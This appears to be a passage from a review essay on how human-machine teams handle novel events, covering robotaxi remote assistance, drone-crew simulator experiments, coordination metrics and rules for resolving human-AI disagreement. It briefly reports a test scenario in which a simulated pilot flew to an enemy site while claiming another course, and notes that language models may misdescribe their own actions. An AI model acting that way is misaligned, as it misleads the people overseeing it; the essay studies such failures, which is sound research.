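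Giving a remote helper more authority is risky because the helper may misread the scene. All seven companies in Markey's inquiry claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) notes that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Smith raises the possibility that, during the power cut, the cars instead rejected everything the assistants could suggest. Designers have to decide which error is worse, and the answer may differ between a car approaching a school bus and one blocking an ambulance.

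### Making the fallback more reliable

Defenders of a human fallback can accept most of these problems and change the design. The simplest change is to have the machine reach a safe state before it asks a person for help, which removes the deadline. A car parked at the kerb can wait 45 minutes without blocking anyone. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue, and Smith has pushed for a minimum standard for what qualifies. In his view, a highly automated vehicle falls short of the standard expected of it if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

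A machine can stop safely only if there is a safe place to stop and it can identify that place. An aircraft in flight cannot simply pull over. Wray and colleagues point out that a fallback chosen in advance can fail for the same reason as the original plan, because it also depends on designers' assumptions about when to use it. Pulling over is sensible on an ordinary street but may block the only evacuation route in a wildfire.

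Requests can also be graded by urgency, so that a car blocking a fire engine goes ahead of one waiting in a side street. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a form of triage. For aircraft, *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* proposes increasing or decreasing support in reversible steps instead of switching all control at once. It predicts that pilots would stay more engaged and recover better, except when harm is too close for gradual steps. Researchers have yet to test this proposal. Grading requests also relies on the machine to judge their urgency, which it may do badly in a situation it does not understand.

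Companies can arrange extra staff for surges. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should ensure there are backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the queue example, this would mean finding 90 more trained operators within a few minutes. Waymo told the hearing that it can add assistants as demand rises, but could not say how many it had added for surges.

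Practice helps with the loss of skill and some of the delay in understanding. Simulators let people rehearse rare failures, false alarms and conflicting recommendations before they meet them at work. Nobody can rehearse an event that nobody has thought of, and Bainbridge concluded that training for unknown faults should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Exercises can also test the organisation. A drill in which 800 cars requested help at once might have exposed the weakness in San Francisco beforehand, even if its planners had imagined an earthquake instead of a power cut.

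When waiting is more dangerous than a machine's likely mistakes, the machine may need to act alone. The fighter-aviation framework allows emergency actions that people authorise in advance, if the actions are limited, certified and visible to the pilot. A system that required confirmation could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

Waymo's main remedy after the power cut is a way to tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals don't need to contact an assistant, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help it respond sooner.

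This keeps a role for people but changes what they decide. Someone can establish once that a region has lost power, instead of answering hundreds of separate questions about junctions. In the queue example, an instruction that removed nine out of ten requests would cut the load from 200 a minute to 20, the most that the ten operators can answer. However, a mistaken instruction affects every car at once.

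The remedy also covers only the kind of event that has already happened. Labelling regions without power would not have helped the cars deal with the crowds on 4 July. A fleet-wide alert based on any unusual rise in requests would be more general, because it can signal a problem before anyone has identified it.

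## Team coordination when something unexpected happens

Unlike a remote assistant, who can make a decision for a stalled car, the members of a drone crew can't do each other's jobs. If the pilot keeps repeating its requests, the navigator and photographer still need it to fly the aircraft, so they have to get it working again or find a way around the fault. Either way they must coordinate, which means fitting together what each of them does and when. Researchers have two main accounts of how teams do this, which lead to different expectations about novel events.

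### Matching knowledge or interaction

One account attributes good coordination to shared mental models, meaning that team members have matching ideas about the task and each other. On this account, a novel event does harm when it makes those ideas wrong or changes one member's ideas but not another's. Members should therefore learn about each other's jobs beforehand and explain changes as they happen. But a crew can also share a false belief, such as that the pilot program understands every message.

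According to interactive team cognition, a theory that Nancy Cooke and others published in 2013, a team's thinking takes place in its members' interactions, that is, in who tells whom what and when. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, describe a team as a dynamical system, whose next state depends on its present one. The team tends to return to familiar patterns of behaviour, but a strong enough disturbance can push it into a new one. On this view, a team copes with novelty if it changes how it communicates to suit the event. Its members may have all the necessary knowledge between them and still fail because a message arrives late or goes to the wrong person.

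The accounts overlap, since people need some idea of their teammates' jobs to know whom to ask, but they differ on which crew should do best when the pilot fails. Someone who favours shared models would expect it to be the best-informed crew, while someone who favours interactive team cognition would expect it to be the crew that changes its communication fastest, even if nobody on it can explain the fault.

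### The drone-crew experiments

Researchers at Arizona State University ran four relevant experiments in the drone simulator. The 40-minute missions usually had 11 to 13 targets.

| Experiment | Crews | Who was the pilot? | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 20 | A participant, whom half the crews believed to be a program | 5 |
| Synthetic pilot | 30 | A program, an untrained participant or a trained experimenter (10 crews each) | 5 |
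| Failures | 20 (22 in other papers) | An experimenter posing as a program | 10 |
| Training | 30 | An experimenter posing as a program | 5 |

In the belief experiment, crews that thought their pilot was a program took good photographs less efficiently and planned less. They also gave more suggestions, liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload. Their pilots were ordinary people who could write whatever they wanted, so limited machine ability can't explain these differences. The belief may not explain them fully either, because the other crews met their pilot in person before the missions. These crews never saw theirs, which may have made planning together harder.

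The synthetic pilot in the experiment was a real program built with ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human thinking. It could fly the drone and ask for information it needed, but it was poor at recognizing what its teammates needed from it. Ambiguous or cryptic messages sometimes made it malfunction. The trained experimenters, by contrast, followed a script for requesting information at the right moments.

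The unexpected events in this experiment, called roadblocks, were extra targets that the researchers added to the missions. Crews with a trained experimenter as pilot overcame the most roadblocks. Crews with the program and crews with an untrained human pilot handled them equally well, although the program's crews were less efficient at photographing targets in general. Demir, McNeese and Cooke's summary gives no counts of roadblocks overcome. Because the program matched untrained pilots, the result does not show that replacing a person with a machine made crews worse at handling surprises.

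The pilot also affected how the other two communicated. Crews with the program mostly requested information, while all-human crews more often sent it before anyone asked. Demir, McNeese and Cooke call this entrainment, meaning one member's influence on the whole team's habits. A machine teammate's poor communication can therefore spread to exchanges between people.

### Determinism: how often a team repeats itself

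The researchers measured rigid coordination with a statistic called determinism. For every minute of a mission, they recorded which members had sent a message. They then looked for minutes with the same pattern, and checked whether the minutes that followed also matched. In simplified form:

determinism = matches that are part of a repeated sequence / all matches

Suppose A is a minute in which only the navigator writes, B one in which only the pilot writes, and C one in which only the photographer writes. A crew that produces ABCABC has three matches: minutes 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. These matches follow one another, so determinism is 3/3, or 100%. A crew that produces ABCBAC also uses each pattern twice, but its matches don't follow one another, so its determinism is 0%.

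Demir, McNeese and Cooke illustrate the results with single crews. In the belief experiment, a crew that thought its pilot was a program scored 77.6%, compared with 46% for a crew that knew its pilot was human. In the synthetic-pilot experiment, the example crews scored 52% with the program, 34% with an untrained person and 47% with a trained experimenter. Across that whole experiment, the researchers describe coordination as rigid with the program, unstable with untrained people, and metastable, or between the two, with experimenters. The metastable crews performed best. One interpretation is that a crew needs enough routine to work quickly, but not so much that it can't depart from it.

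High determinism can come from silence as well as from a busy routine. In the example crew with the program, it tended to occur when all three members were silent, because silent minutes match each other. The pilot's messages also count toward the score, so a program in that role that writes at regular intervals can raise it even if the people around it adapt. The method also leaves out the content of messages, so a crew that sends new information in the usual order looks rigid.

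Another analysis of the three kinds of pilot avoids some of these problems by including the controls and the aircraft. In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018) found that crews with the program changed their communication, use of the controls and aircraft movement least as conditions changed. Crews with untrained human pilots changed how they flew but not how they communicated, and they overcame no more roadblocks than crews with the program. Only the experimenters' crews changed all three. These results fit interactive team cognition, but the experimenters were also experts at the task, so their crews might have done better anyway.

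### When the display fails and when the pilot fails

In the failures experiment, the researchers tested faults in the technology itself. Automation failures removed information from the pilot's or photographer's screen for five to seven minutes, and the crew had to supply it by chat. During autonomy failures, the supposed program repeated requests, applied the wrong settings, and sometimes left a target before the photographer was ready. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to an enemy site while claiming to be going somewhere else.

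As the missions went on, crews overcame more of the automation failures, which affected the displays, but fewer of the autonomy failures, which affected the pilot. They did poorly against the cyber-attack. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) suggests three reasons why the pilot's failures were harder to overcome than the display failures. A crew member who loses a display usually tells the others, odd behaviour by the pilot takes longer to identify, and people may trust the machine too much and themselves too little. All three would apply to a real AI pilot that fails to detect a novel situation.

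The decline over time may reflect harder problems in the later missions rather than crews getting worse at solving them. According to the published schedule, the autonomy failure in each of the last three missions was that the pilot misinterpreted its instructions, whereas earlier missions had a mixture of failure types. The final mission also had more targets.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke compare two crews in the final mission. Every member of the stronger crew wrote more during each failure, and the crew overcame all the failures, including the cyber-attack. The weaker crew communicated well during the display failure and overcame it, but its navigator wrote nothing while the pilot was malfunctioning. The crews' overall determinism scores were similar, at 48% and 54%, and did not reveal this important lapse in communication.

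In *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, Lematta (2019) looked for messages that were new to a team in content or in who sent them to whom. Teams sent more of these messages in missions that introduced a new kind of failure. High-performing teams sent more than middle-performing ones. Lematta had also expected them to send more than low-performing teams, but did not report that result. Trying new ways of communicating is probably part of dealing with novelty, but a struggling team may do it too.

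### How quickly a team reorganises

If changing the pattern of interaction helps, the speed of the change should matter. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (2023), tested this using data from the failures and training experiments. Every second, they combined 39 signals from the chat, the controls and the aircraft into one overall state. They then calculated how varied the states had been over the previous two minutes, using entropy:

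H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of time the crew spends in each state. Entropy is 0 if the crew stays in one state for the whole two minutes, and 2 if it divides the time equally among four states. A rise in entropy means the crew is reorganising.

Relaxation time is how long a system takes to reorganise and settle after a disturbance. Grimm and colleagues split it into three measurements, all starting when the failure begins. If entropy first rises above a threshold at 60 seconds, peaks at 150 and is above the threshold for the last time at 240, these are the initial, peak and end times, respectively. They are meant to capture when the crew starts to respond, adapts most and recovers.

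During autonomy failures in the failures experiment, crews with shorter relaxation times for the aircraft's behaviour photographed the affected target more efficiently, with moderate correlations of about −0.32 to −0.33. For automation failures the correlations were weak, and several had the opposite sign, with slower crews doing slightly better. The researchers calculated 192 correlations for this experiment. If these were independent, about 10 would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. There were 32 significant correlations, but many came in sets of three because the initial, peak and end times gave almost the same result.

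Crews reorganised more during failures than in normal flight, and most during autonomy failures. High-, medium- and low-performing crews reorganised by similar amounts, which is evidence against the idea that better teams change more. When crews reorganise may matter more than how much, though the evidence for this is uneven.

A short relaxation time doesn't prove recovery either, because a crew that has given up will also return to ordinary levels of activity. In addition, the researchers based the threshold on entropy values during the same failure so that they could obtain all three times for every failure.

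### A resilience score with two meanings

To check relaxation time against performance, Grimm and colleagues also calculated a "ground truth resilience score":

score = efficiency on the next target − efficiency on the failure target

Efficiency starts at 1,000 for each target. A crew loses a point for every second the drone spends within range of the target, and 200 points if it misses the photograph. Three invented crews show why the score is hard to interpret:

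| Crew | Failure target | Next target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers after a bad result | 400 | 820 | 420 |
| Hardly affected by the failure | 800 | 830 | 30 |
| Weak on both targets | 300 | 320 | 20 |

The crew with the highest score recovered well, but most people would prefer the crew that scored 30 because it was more robust. The failure barely affected its performance, so it had little to recover. The weak crew scored nearly the same for the opposite reason. A designer who tried to maximise this score could favour crews whose performance collapses before recovering.

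Grimm and colleagues recognise the ambiguity and recommend looking at performance on both targets. When they classified crews by their most common pattern, 29 did well on both, 9 did badly and then recovered, 19 did badly on both, and none did well and then badly. These counts are best treated as rough proportions, because they add up to 57 and the two experiments had only 52 crews.

The researchers also cite a correlation of −0.63 between efficiency on the failure target and the score as evidence that low scores mostly reflected robustness. This is weak evidence, because the score is calculated by subtracting that efficiency. If results on the two targets were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would still be about −0.71.

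### Training the exchange or the expectations

The training experiment comes closest to comparing the two accounts of coordination. Johnson and colleagues first examined the three most and three least effective crews from the failures experiment. Display failures seemed to require sharing information quickly, and pilot failures seemed to require persistence. The researchers designed training for each type of failure and assigned ten crews to each kind of training and another ten to ordinary training.

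In coordination training, the pilot set an example during one practice mission by waiting only 20 seconds, instead of 60, before asking for missing information or sending its own. In calibration training, the researchers told crews that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. The pilot then responded late during the practice mission, and a researcher prompted the crew to try again. Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with display failures and calibration training to help with pilot failures.

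Neither prediction held. Coordination training made no detectable difference to display failures, but crews that received it were more likely than the control group to overcome pilot failures, including the cyber-attack, and were more efficient at photographing targets. They also had the highest anticipation ratio, which is the number of times members sent information divided by the number of times they requested it.

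Calibration training did not improve performance. After all five missions, crews that received it agreed more with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than the other groups did, but a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no such difference. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could fly the drone, so crews had to keep relying on the pilot or give up. Accurate expectations might help a team more when it can choose another way of doing the task.

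The experiment can't separate interactive team cognition from shared mental models as explanations. Changing how crews exchanged information helped, whereas changing what they expected did not, which seems to favour interactive team cognition. But the slides for coordination training also taught people what information their teammates had and encouraged them to share it. A shared mental model would include such knowledge about teammates.

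Coordination training showed no benefit for display failures. Some of these failures required crews to send information by a new route. For example, when the photographer's messages stopped reaching the pilot, the navigator had to pass them on. The training rehearsed only the normal sequence, so it made the routine faster without giving crews practice at departing from it. The experiment could also have missed modest effects, since each group had ten crews and each crew faced three pilot failures and four display failures.

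### When events outpace the machine's reports

Faults in the drone simulator lasted long enough for the crew to question the pilot, but *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) covers situations that change faster than people can follow what their machines are doing. David Woods, who studies how people and automation handle breakdowns, calls the result miscoordination. Each machine may act sensibly given its model of the world, but that model no longer matches the situation, and the people don't know what the machine will do next.

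Suppose an AI pilot reports its altitude and speed once a minute. If the pilot changes one of them every two minutes, the crew learns of each change before the next. In a storm, the pilot may make a change every 15 seconds, so the latest report is probably out of date by the time the photographer has adjusted the camera to it. Asking for an update also takes time, and the answer may be out of date when it arrives. The crew communicates as well as before, but the task now requires faster communication.

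Woods draws on a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues (2025). In some cases, automated systems changed their configuration without making this clear to the flight crew, or left it unclear who or what controlled a function. One system could compensate for another's fault, which hid the fault and could put the aircraft in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Control sometimes returned to the crew late and abruptly. The machines' misbehaviour could also make events unfold faster, leaving less time to diagnose the problem.

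These cases show how coordination can fail, but not how often, since investigators study flights on which something went wrong. They also involve conventional aircraft automation. Still, they reveal a problem that would have been hard to detect in the drone experiments, where the crew included only one machine. Pilots have to understand several automated systems and how those systems affect each other. They also play a central part in resolving trouble by reconfiguring the systems, which is harder when they can't tell how the systems are configured.

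Woods proposes displays that show what each software agent will do next, given what else is happening. A photographer who can see that the drone is about to climb can prepare the camera instead of reacting to a late report. So far, only custom-made examples exist. Such displays also depend on how well the machine can predict its own actions, which may be poorly in a novel situation.

### Do the results apply to language-model teammates?

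None of the drone experiments used a large language model. The synthetic pilot dates from the 2010s, and the experimenters who posed as machines copied its limited vocabulary. This probably caused some of the rigidity. A current language model can understand an ambiguous message or ask what it means, and developers can instruct it to tell teammates about changes without being asked.

Better language skills in machines might not remove the whole problem. In the belief experiment, crews that thought the pilots were machines planned less, even though the pilots were people with full command of language. That finding may be out of date, because people who use chat assistants every day probably expect more from a machine teammate than students did then. They might plan with it more readily, or they might check it less.

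Timing could remain a weakness, as it was for GPT-5 on Gaia2's tasks with deadlines. An AI pilot that thinks for too long would send information late, even if its messages were well written. The drone experiments suggest that its crew might adopt the same habits. Developers could reduce these delays by letting a model send a brief warning before it finishes reasoning.

A language-model pilot also has to understand the event well enough to report it. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, Grok-4.20 recognised problems much more often than it diagnosed them. In a team, this could lead to confident messages about the wrong fault. Explanations may also help people less than designers expect. Woods mentions a study in which they did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. Neither Gaia2 nor Singh and colleagues' experiments included human teammates, so they show what errors a model might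 make but do not test whether a crew would catch them.

The scripted faults were also easier to see in one respect, because a pilot that asks the same question five times is obviously malfunctioning. A language model may be mistaken about what it is doing and still describe it fluently and plausibly. The closest match in the drone experiments is the cyber-attack, in which the pilot's messages did not match its actions. Crews handled the attack badly, although it came only at the end of the longest and busiest series of missions. The chat alone gave no sign of trouble, so crews had to compare the pilot's messages with the drone's actual course to detect it.

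## Disagreement and conflict between people and machines

Team members are in conflict when they have incompatible assessments, goals or claims to authority, and this affects what the team does. For example, if the navigator notices that the drone isn't heading where the pilot says it is, the crew must decide which account to act on. If two team members estimate the wind differently but both estimates lead to the same course, they disagree but are not in conflict.

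Matthews, Cumings and colleagues note in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (2026) that disagreement about a task can benefit human teams that manage it constructively, while personal conflict typically harms performance. In a human-machine team, disagreement may also be the only sign that something novel has happened.

### How one event can cause several conflicts

Suppose smoke from a wildfire drifts over the drone crew's next target, and the pilot is a program that doesn't represent smoke. The pilot reports clear air, but the photographer's picture is grey. This is a disagreement about facts, and more evidence, such as a photograph from another angle, could settle it. It can arise without carelessness, because the two members have different information. According to the National Academies report, such differences can be expected in military operations that span several domains, where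 people in different roles need very different information.

The crew's goals may also conflict. The pilot's developers gave it the goal of photographing as many targets as possible, so it plans to skip this one. The navigator wants to stay because firefighters need a picture of this place. On ordinary missions both goals led to the same flight plan, so nobody noticed that they differed. Better information about the smoke would not help, since the two could agree about the smoke and still choose differently.

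A third problem is that the crew's rules don't make clear who decides how to respond to a layer of smoke. The pilot may choose the altitude and the navigator may close off areas, but nobody settled in advance whether smoke is a matter of altitude or of area, so both can claim the decision.

Finally, the program acting as pilot may fly on while the photographer is still adjusting the camera. The photographer may then feel let down by a teammate and be slower to help it later, even though the program has no attitude towards the photographer.

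Research on human teams uses similar categories, which Matthews and colleagues apply to machines. Task conflict is about how best to do the job, process conflict is about who should do which part, and status conflict is about members' rank. A robot that gives a trained professional a menial job, such as cleaning up after it, could cause status conflict. Relationship conflict is personal animosity. One type can lead to another, for example when somebody takes a disagreement about the task as criticism. Matthews and colleagues leave conflicts of goals out of their theory because they assume a team whose overall goals are well defined.

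In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) tested how people treat a machine that has failed. Each of 54 people played two computer games in which they and a robot moved boxes out of a house. Either could carry a light box alone, or a medium box at a thirtieth of normal speed, but a heavy box needed both. For half the players, the robot made mistakes in the second game. It broke eight boxes, delivered four to the wrong place and went for three out of order.

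Among players with the faulty robot, trust in it fell from 4.1 to 1.4 on a five-point scale, and liking for it fell from 4.4 to 2.3. Both ratings hardly changed among the other players. When the robot called for help, the first group took an average of 30 seconds to respond, up from 15, while the others sped up from 12 seconds to 7.

The effect on response time was small by the usual statistical standard, and there was no significant difference in how often players asked the robot for help or carried boxes with it. Slower help need not mean that players resented the robot, since it makes sense to spend less time with a robot that breaks things. Whatever the reason, people may respond more slowly to a machine's requests for help after it has failed in unfamiliar conditions.

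### Siding with the machine

For disagreements about facts, a team might adopt the rule of following whichever member is right more often. Suppose a person and a machine both answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows the right target. In ordinary cases, the machine is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. In novel cases, the machine is right 50% of the time and the person 70%. One case in ten is novel, and the two make their errors independently within each kind of case. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

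| | Ordinary cases | Novel cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 648 | 35 | 683 |
| Only the machine is right | 162 | 15 | 177 |
| Only the person is right | 72 | 35 | 107 |
| Both are wrong | 18 | 15 | 33 |

The person and the machine disagree in 284 cases, and the machine is right in 177 of these (62%). A team that always sides with the machine gets 860 cases right, while one that always sides with the person gets 790. But when they disagree about a novel case, the machine is right only 30% of the time (15 out of 50). Always siding with the machine therefore gives the better total, but it overrules the person in novel cases, where the person is usually right.

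If the team could tell which cases were novel, it would side with the person in those and get 880 right. It can't learn this from its overall record, in which the machine looks more reliable.

The better rule also depends on how common novelty is. If q is the share of cases that are novel, the two kinds of disagreement occur at these rates:

only the machine is right: 0.18(1 − q) + 0.15q

only the person is right: 0.08(1 − q) + 0.35q

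They are equal when 0.10(1 − q) = 0.20q, or q = 1/3, so the team should side with the person when more than a third of cases are novel. Smoke over the whole area could push the share above a third within minutes, while the crew still follows a rule based on months of clear weather.

In this calculation, all mistakes are equally bad. If a mistake in a novel case were 20 times as bad as one in an ordinary case, the team should side with the person whenever more than about 2.4% of cases are novel.

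### When nobody disagrees

Agreement between the person and the machine is good evidence that they are right in ordinary cases, but weaker evidence in novel ones. In the example, they agree about 666 ordinary cases and are both wrong in 18 of them, or about 3%. They also agree about 50 novel cases and are both wrong in 15 of them, or 30%. Nothing prompts the team to check these 15 cases, as a disagreement would.

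The example assumes that the person answers independently, but in practice people often see the machine's answer first. Suppose that, in novel cases, the person switches to the machine's answer four times out of five when the two disagree. Switching corrects 12 of the person's mistakes but replaces 28 of their correct answers with wrong ones. Disagreements fall from 50 to 10, the number of novel cases in which both are wrong rises from 15 to 43, and the person is right in 54% of novel cases instead of 70%. Someone who judged the team by its rate of disagreement would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

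A 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* found that people can adopt a machine's errors even in cases they would have judged well alone. The researchers describe the study in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not.

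The participants worked either without AI or with one or both of two kinds of AI help: a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, and annotations on the patient's vital signs. Their judgement was 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone affected judgement in a similar way to predictions, but less strongly.

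A fall can exceed 100% because the researchers compared each result with how well participants working without AI told emergencies from other cases. Suppose unaided nurses rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients. The 3-point gap would be their baseline. A fall of 100% would close the gap, and a fall of 120% would reverse it, so that patients without an emergency caused slightly more concern than those with one.

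The nurses consistently misjudged some cases when they saw a misleading prediction from the algorithm, although unaided nurses found the same cases easy. The nurses and the algorithm had complementary strengths, so in principle the nurses should have been able to correct these predictions. Further analyses suggest that they did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers think the predictions changed how the nurses thought about the patients. They do not attribute the errors to laziness or a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI.

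An average would hide most of this. If an accurate prediction typically brings a 60% gain and a misleading one a 108% loss, and one prediction in ten is misleading, the average change would be 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or an improvement of about 43%. A hospital that looked only at that figure would consider the tool successful.

The misleading cases are only a proxy for novel ones. They differed from the other cases in how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm can be badly wrong about a kind of patient that was common in its training data. Nurses might handle real novelty better if the patient's condition looked strange enough to make them suspicious, or worse because they would not find the case easy themselves. Nearly all of the participants were students reading old records, so the size of the effect could be different among experienced staff on a ward.

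### Reliance when the data shift

Researchers can study unfamiliar cases more directly by giving people a model's advice on cases unlike its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that most earlier experiments tested the AI under the best possible conditions. Experimenters split a dataset at random, trained a model on one part and tested it on the other, so the test cases resembled the training cases. People in these experiments usually did better with the AI than without it, but the AI did better still on its own.

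Liu and colleagues added test cases that differed from the training data. They illustrate this with a model trained only on older defendants that has to judge younger ones. Their participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using two datasets, or guessed people's professions from short biographies.

On familiar cases, the AI alone tended to beat the human-AI teams in every task. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, where the teams occasionally did slightly better than the AI at predicting reoffending. This fits the worked example, in which the person becomes more useful as the machine becomes less accurate. But the gap would also shrink if the AI got worse and people did equally well in both conditions, so a smaller gap does not prove that people contributed more.

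When predicting reoffending, participants agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar defendants and were also less likely to accept its wrong predictions. With biographies, however, they agreed with the AI more often on the unfamiliar ones. A designer who relies on people to become more cautious when a machine handles unfamiliar cases would therefore need to check that they do so in the particular task.

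These cases were also less extreme than ones where the model lacks the right category, because a younger defendant still either reoffends or does not. People might find it easier to reject advice about something the model has no category for, such as a leaf that it labels as an insect.

### Tool or teammate

Matthews and colleagues propose that a person's response to a conflict depends on their mental model of the machine. If they see it as an advanced tool, they treat the disagreement as a technical problem and look for faulty data or methods. If they see it as something like a person, they look for its motives and may take the disagreement personally. A humanlike voice or appearance encourages the second view, and some people see machines as human more readily than others. The same person can switch between the two views, for example as they have more conversations with the machine.

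For technical disagreements, Matthews and colleagues use the Brunswik lens model, which describes a judgement as a weighted sum of cues. Suppose a person and a program check emails for phishing, which is an attempt to trick the reader into giving away information. They consider two cues, spelling errors and a forged sender address, and flag an email that scores 2 or more:

| | Weight of spelling errors | Weight of forged address | Score for an email with only spelling errors |
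|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 1 | 3 (flagged) |
| Program | 1 | 3 | 1 (not flagged) |

The weights show exactly why the person and the machine disagree. The team can compare the weights with how well each cue has predicted phishing in the past, or average them as a compromise.

Novelty can make this compromise useless. Suppose criminals start writing their emails with a language model and stop making spelling errors. An email with errors now probably comes from a colleague in a hurry, so the correct weight for spelling errors is close to zero. The person's 3 and the program's 1 are both too high, and averaging them gives 2, which is worse than the program's weight. The change won't show up in the record until enough new examples build up.

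Teams also cannot average their views when they disagree about what happened. For example, HYDRA may explain a lost aircraft by longer missile range while the commander explains it by enemy jets. The team then has to find out whether one explanation fits the evidence better. Matthews and colleagues call this a conflict of narratives and expect it to become personal more easily, because people usually interpret stories in terms of characters and intentions.

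In one experiment, making a robot more humanlike did not help people and the robot compromise. Participants in an immersive simulation judged whether urban scenes contained a threat, and a robot partner gave its own assessment, which usually contradicted theirs. In some conditions, participants could have a scripted dialogue with the robot, which justified its view. In one of these, they also heard its "inner speech", the steps of its assessment spoken aloud. Control groups got either a single message explaining the robot's reasoning or a statement that it meant well.

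Matthews and colleagues expected dialogue and inner speech to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but both made the collaboration worse. They suggest that a talking robot seemed like an obstructive teammate, whereas people who saw it as a tool could accept that it was sometimes wrong. Another possible explanation is that a scripted robot cannot respond to a new argument. Hearing more from a partner that usually disagrees may also make the disagreement more noticeable.

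Other research supports the distinction between tool and teammate. In a questionnaire with 20 security scenarios, people's trust in a robot that detected chemical traces was partly separate from their trust in one that judged whether somebody looked aggressive. People may think of the robot differently in the two roles, or they may just expect machines to be better at chemistry than at reading people. Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary, and evidence is lacking on how seeing a machine as human affects how people reason and argue with it.

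### Fixed authority

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to decide in advance who has final authority. This is quick, makes responsibility clear, and works for conflicts of goals as well as disagreements about facts. The navigator who wants the firefighters' photograph, for example, needs only the authority to override the pilot program.

In the worked example, giving the person the last word reduces accuracy, getting 79% of cases right compared with 86% for the machine. However, Liu and colleagues point out that many researchers argue on ethical and legal grounds that people should make the final decision in matters such as criminal justice and medical diagnosis.

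Operators often make the final decision even if nobody has given them that authority. According to Matthews and colleagues, older research on automation suggests that people commonly deal with a conflict by ignoring the machine and relying on their own judgement. This may be the right choice in a novel situation, but operators lose the machine's help in cases where it is right and miss the chance to learn which cases those are.

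Giving the machine final authority creates different problems. People resist a robot's authority because they doubt its legitimacy and fear domination or a loss of autonomy. If they have to accept a judgement they think is wrong, a disagreement about the task may become personal. The machine also keeps its authority when something happens that its designers did not foresee, unless somebody can take it away.

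### Authority that depends on the situation

A team could instead let the machine decide ordinary cases and the person decide novel ones. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes such a system. For each case, a program called a router estimates whether the person or the algorithm would decide better. The router is also a learned model, so its estimates are less reliable on cases unlike its training data. A separate detector therefore sends unfamiliar cases to the person before they reach the router.

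They make the detector's boundary adjustable, because the algorithm may still do better than the person on cases only slightly outside its training data. The worked example shows how much this matters. With the detector from the handover example, which catches 95% of novel cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of ordinary ones, the results would be:

| Who decides | Correct if 1 case in 1,000 is novel (%) | Correct if 1 in 10 is novel (%) | Correct if 1 in 2 is novel (%) |
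|---|---|---|---|
| Always the person | 80.0 | 79.0 | 75.0 |
| Always the machine | 90.0 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| The person after an alarm, otherwise the machine | 89.8 | 87.7 | 79.4 |

Shifting authority works best when novelty is fairly common. When novelty is very rare, the rule does slightly worse than always following the machine, because each false alarm gives an ordinary case to the person, who is less accurate on such cases. An alarm should shift authority only if the case has more than a one-in-three chance of actually being novel. The 4.5% chance in the handover example is far below that, but it would be enough to justify asking the person if mistakes in novel cases were 20 times as harmful as mistakes in ordinary ones.

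This rule settles who decides only if both members accept an alarm as the test. In the wildfire, the pilot program would raise no alarm about smoke it can't represent, so it would keep its authority even though the photographer can see that the situation is abnormal. Letting the person declare a case novel would solve that problem, but it would also let someone who merely dislikes the machine's answer overrule it. A team might therefore ask for a reason and review such decisions afterwards.

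### Stated uncertainty

If the machine gives a confidence level with each answer, the team can decide case by case whose judgment to follow, without settling in advance who has authority. Suppose the machine gives a 60% probability that a photograph shows a certain insect, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the person is 80% sure that it does not, or 4 to 1. If both figures are accurate, the two judgments are independent and both answers were equally likely to start with, the odds against the insect are 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, so the team should go with the person.

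But if the photograph shows a leaf and the classifier reports the insect at 94%, or odds of nearly 16 to 1, the same calculation wrongly favours the insect by about 4 to 1. Combining stated confidence therefore works only if novelty lowers the machine's confidence.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports an online study in which people saw health predictions with a confidence score based on how familiar the data were to the model. They trusted predictions with a high score more and were more willing to make the right medical decision. When the score was low, they trusted the prediction less and were less willing to make a decision. An accurate score could therefore help people, but a wrong one could mislead them just as easily. A low score also leaves them without advice on what to do, which matters more for a nurse at a bedside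 than for someone who can wait for a doctor.

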